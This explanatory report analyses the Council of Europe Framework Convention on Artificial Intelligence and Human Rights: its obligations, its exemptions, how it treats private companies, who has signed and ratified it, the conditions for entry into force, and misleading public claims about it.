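The signing took place at a conference of justice ministers. According to the Council of Europe's press release, seven member states signed that day (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom), along with Israel, the United States and the EU. The Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called the text "strong and balanced" and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, but the first came 20 months later.

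Besides calling the treaty the first of its kind, the release claims that countries from all over the world will be eligible to join. The treaty text, Council of Europe (2024), is more restrictive. Only member states, the EU and the non-member states that helped to draft the Convention can sign it. Any other country must wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which requires the consent of every party. Brazil and India, for example, cannot join yet.

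The release also claims that the Convention covers the entire lifecycle of AI systems. This is broadly right, since its duties run from design to retirement, but there is an exemption for research. The release doesn't mention this or any other exemption, or that states can choose how to deal with private companies. It gives the rule for entry into force correctly.

Eunews and Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* both carried a post by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, hailing the Convention's signing as the EU's AI Act going global. This is misleading because, although the EU uses the AI Act to carry out the Convention, other states that join take on no duty to copy the Act.

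### What the Convention requires

The Convention's duties fall on governments and the EU. A company has to do only what the relevant country's law or policy requires. Each party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a country whose existing laws already meet its duties may not need new ones. The Council of Europe's explanatory report also counts administrative measures, guidance and court rulings as possible measures. The Convention aims to make existing human rights effective where AI is involved, and the report states that it is not intended to create new ones.

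The treaty has seven core principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some are more demanding than others. Parties must have measures to ensure accountability for harm and adequate transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content. They take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability. The treaty only calls on them to enable supervised test environments for safe innovation. A separate article requires measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely.

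The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose an immigration office refuses someone a residence permit, largely because an AI system rated the application as suspicious. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that the office documents relevant information about it. Where it is appropriate to give the applicant this information, it must be enough to contest the decision. The applicant must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. But these duties apply only to the extent that the state's other international obligations already require a remedy and its own legal system allows them.

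Parties need measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout a system's life, account for the severity and likelihood of harm, and include documentation. Testing before first use is required "where appropriate". HUDERIA is one optional way to organise this work.

The Convention doesn't ban any use of AI. Each party must assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but may conclude that it doesn't. The treaty summary on the Council of Europe's AI site describes this as a "possibility" of setting "red lines", which leaves out the duty to consider the question. The summary also lists telling people that they are dealing with an AI system as an unqualified requirement, while the treaty only requires parties to "seek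 to ensure" such notice, as appropriate for the context. The summary is a good introduction, but the treaty's articles are a better source for quotations.

Each party to the Convention must have at least one independent and impartial domestic mechanism for checking compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot fine governments, and the Convention gives individuals no procedure for complaining to the Conference.

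### Security, defence and research

The exemptions differ in strength. National defence is entirely outside the Convention, as it is outside the Council of Europe's remit. The wording of this exemption comes from the Council's Statute. The explanatory report adds that other international law still applies to military AI.

A party is "not required" to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. The exemption depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. Ordinary police work is still covered by the Convention unless national security is at stake. For example, the Convention applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but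 may not apply when they use the same software to track a suspected foreign agent. The Convention has no procedure for deciding borderline cases, so the government concerned will usually make the first judgement.

Research and development are exempt from the Convention until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a hiring model on old records could fall under the exemption, but probably not if it tests the model on real applicants. Once the system is available, its design and development should also in principle comply with the Convention, according to the explanatory report. This doesn't cover systems that are never released.

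### Private companies

Article 3(1) treats public and private uses of AI differently. Under point (a), each party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A company that sorts benefit claims for a city council is therefore covered in the same way as the council.

Point (b) covers all other private activity, including that of banks and social media platforms. Each party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a formal declaration when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend that declaration at any time.

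By 23 October 2026, three of the 21 signatories had made declarations, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the treaty's entry in a Dutch government database:

- **Norway** declared at signature that it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- **The EU** declared at ratification that it will apply the same chapters to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and that it will do so by implementing the AI Act. It added that other EU law may contribute.
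- **Ukraine** declared at signature that it will take other appropriate measures, without naming any.

A supermarket chain that uses AI to screen job applicants illustrates the differences. In Norway, the government would have to apply the Convention's own standards, such as those on transparency and equality, to the chain. In the EU, the chain's duties would come mainly from the AI Act, which classes many hiring tools as high-risk and sets detailed rules for them. Ukraine could choose anything from a new law to a voluntary code, and an applicant couldn't tell from its declaration which it had chosen.

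The EU's choice looks formally similar to Norway's, but it depends on how well the AI Act matches the Convention. Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to particular categories of system, while the Convention's principles are not limited in this way. This difference may be small in practice because the Convention also lets parties adjust their measures to the level of risk.

The other signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice. Bosnia and Herzegovina made no declaration when it signed, so it had to declare its choice when it ratified on 28 October.

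### The criticism and the reply

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) welcomed the draft treaty in 2024 but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP, a civil society group, called this a potential loophole in enforcement. The criticism still applies to the final text, which has the same division between points (a) and (b) as the draft reproduced in a PACE document.

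The objection is serious because private companies build most AI systems and use many of those that affect people's lives. The explanatory report confirms that a state can address private-sector risks without new legislation and that voluntary measures may count. A government could therefore ratify the Convention, cite an industry code and require little change from companies. The exemptions for security, defence and research exclude further areas from the Convention, including some where the people affected are unlikely to learn that AI was involved.

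The explanatory report is the closest thing to a reply from the negotiators. It says that the duty in point (b) is binding even though the measures can vary, and that acknowledging a risk is not enough to fulfil the duty. Parties also may not use their choice to reduce their existing human rights obligations. The report justifies the flexibility by the diversity of the parties' legal systems and the very wide range of uses of AI. For states that choose other measures, the drafters expect the approach to develop as their regulation of the private sector evolves.

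Supporters can add that looser terms made it easier for non-European states to join. The report doesn't state this directly, but it records that the Committee of Ministers decided to let such states into the negotiations, and 11 took part. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, also links the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it (Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

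Five of those 11 states have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None had ratified by the end of October 2026, so the flexibility may have helped win signatures but has not yet produced a binding commitment from outside Europe. The critics have the better argument on private companies, because a state can satisfy the formal requirement without identifying a single measure, as Ukraine's declaration illustrates. Their case is weaker on defence, because the organisation has no mandate there and the EU's AI Act also excludes military and national security uses. The first national reports to the Conference will be a better test of point (b) than the declarations, but reporting cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

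### Who has signed and who has ratified

Signatures came slowly after Vilnius. Montenegro signed in November 2024, seven more states followed during 2025, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21 in its notice on Albania, which signed on 15 June.

The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. The Council of Europe's single-sentence notice doesn't mention how many more ratifications the treaty needs. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had already signed in 2024 and had yet to ratify.

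On 28 October 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from the Treaty Office, includes the ratification. The 2026 leaflet is out of date because it lists only the EU's ratification.

| Group | Signed | Ratified by 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states | 15: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 1: Bosnia and Herzegovina |
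| Non-member states | 5: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | Yes | Yes |

The later records show no change, though they are incomplete. The Council of Europe's list for November had entries up to the 9th, and none concerned the Convention. The Treaty Office's home page of 2 December did not mention the Convention either, but that page carries only selected news. The monthly lists have no year in their titles, so a page headed "December" found in a search may contain the changes for December 2025, when Bosnia and Herzegovina signed.

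### When could it enter into force?

Under Article 30, five signatories must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member. With the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina already counted, the Convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Ratification by Canada, Japan and Norway, for example, would not be enough, because only Norway is a member state.

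Once both conditions are met, a three-month period begins, and the Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. If the decisive fifth ratification came on 10 March 2027, for example, the three months would end on 10 June and the Convention would enter into force on 1 July 2027. A signatory that ratified later would have its own three-month wait, calculated the same way.

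The latest records have gaps, but under the rule the treaty could not have been in force in December 2026. Even if three more signatories had ratified on 1 November, it would have entered into force on 1 March 2027 at the earliest.

None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its members under EU law, but a member counts towards the required ratifications only if it ratifies separately. The missing ratifications from Council of Europe member states will therefore probably have to come from the 19 outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, which is enough, but their national procedures and priorities are delaying ratification.

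### Is it the "first-ever legally binding treaty"?

The phrase was in use before anyone had signed the Convention. It appears in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers the adoption of the text that May. The Council of Europe used it again in Vilnius and in the notice on Albania two years later.

Calling the Convention the "first" is reasonable if it means the first treaty specifically about AI and human rights. Older treaties that are not about AI, such as Convention 108 on data protection, already apply to many uses of it. "Legally binding" correctly describes the type of document, since the Convention will bind its parties once it is in force. But many readers will wrongly take the phrase to mean that governments must already comply. "The first treaty on AI and human rights, not yet in force" would be clearer.

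The AI site adds to the confusion by listing the EU under "Parties". In treaty law, a party is a state or organisation for which the treaty is in force. One that has ratified a treaty not yet in force is a contracting state or organisation. Article 36 of the Convention lists contracting states and parties separately.

### A false report of entry into force

BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, covered the Vilnius signing in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024). According to an update to the article dated August 2025, enough states had ratified the Convention, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025.

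The official record contradicts this. No one ratified the Convention before the EU did in May 2026. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France had not signed. A reader could have found the mistake in August 2025 by checking the Treaty Office's page for treaty number 225, where the ratification column was empty.

The date can also be checked. Under this rule, the decisive ratification must have come in July 2025 for the treaty to enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Treaty Office publishes its changes monthly, so one list would have been enough to confirm or rule out the claim.

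The same page also gave smaller reasons for caution. Another version of the update dates the opening for signature to May 2024, when the Committee of Ministers adopted the text. Secretary General Pejčinović Burić had spoken of a "potentially global reach", but the original article quotes her as saying the treaty is "open and global in reach".
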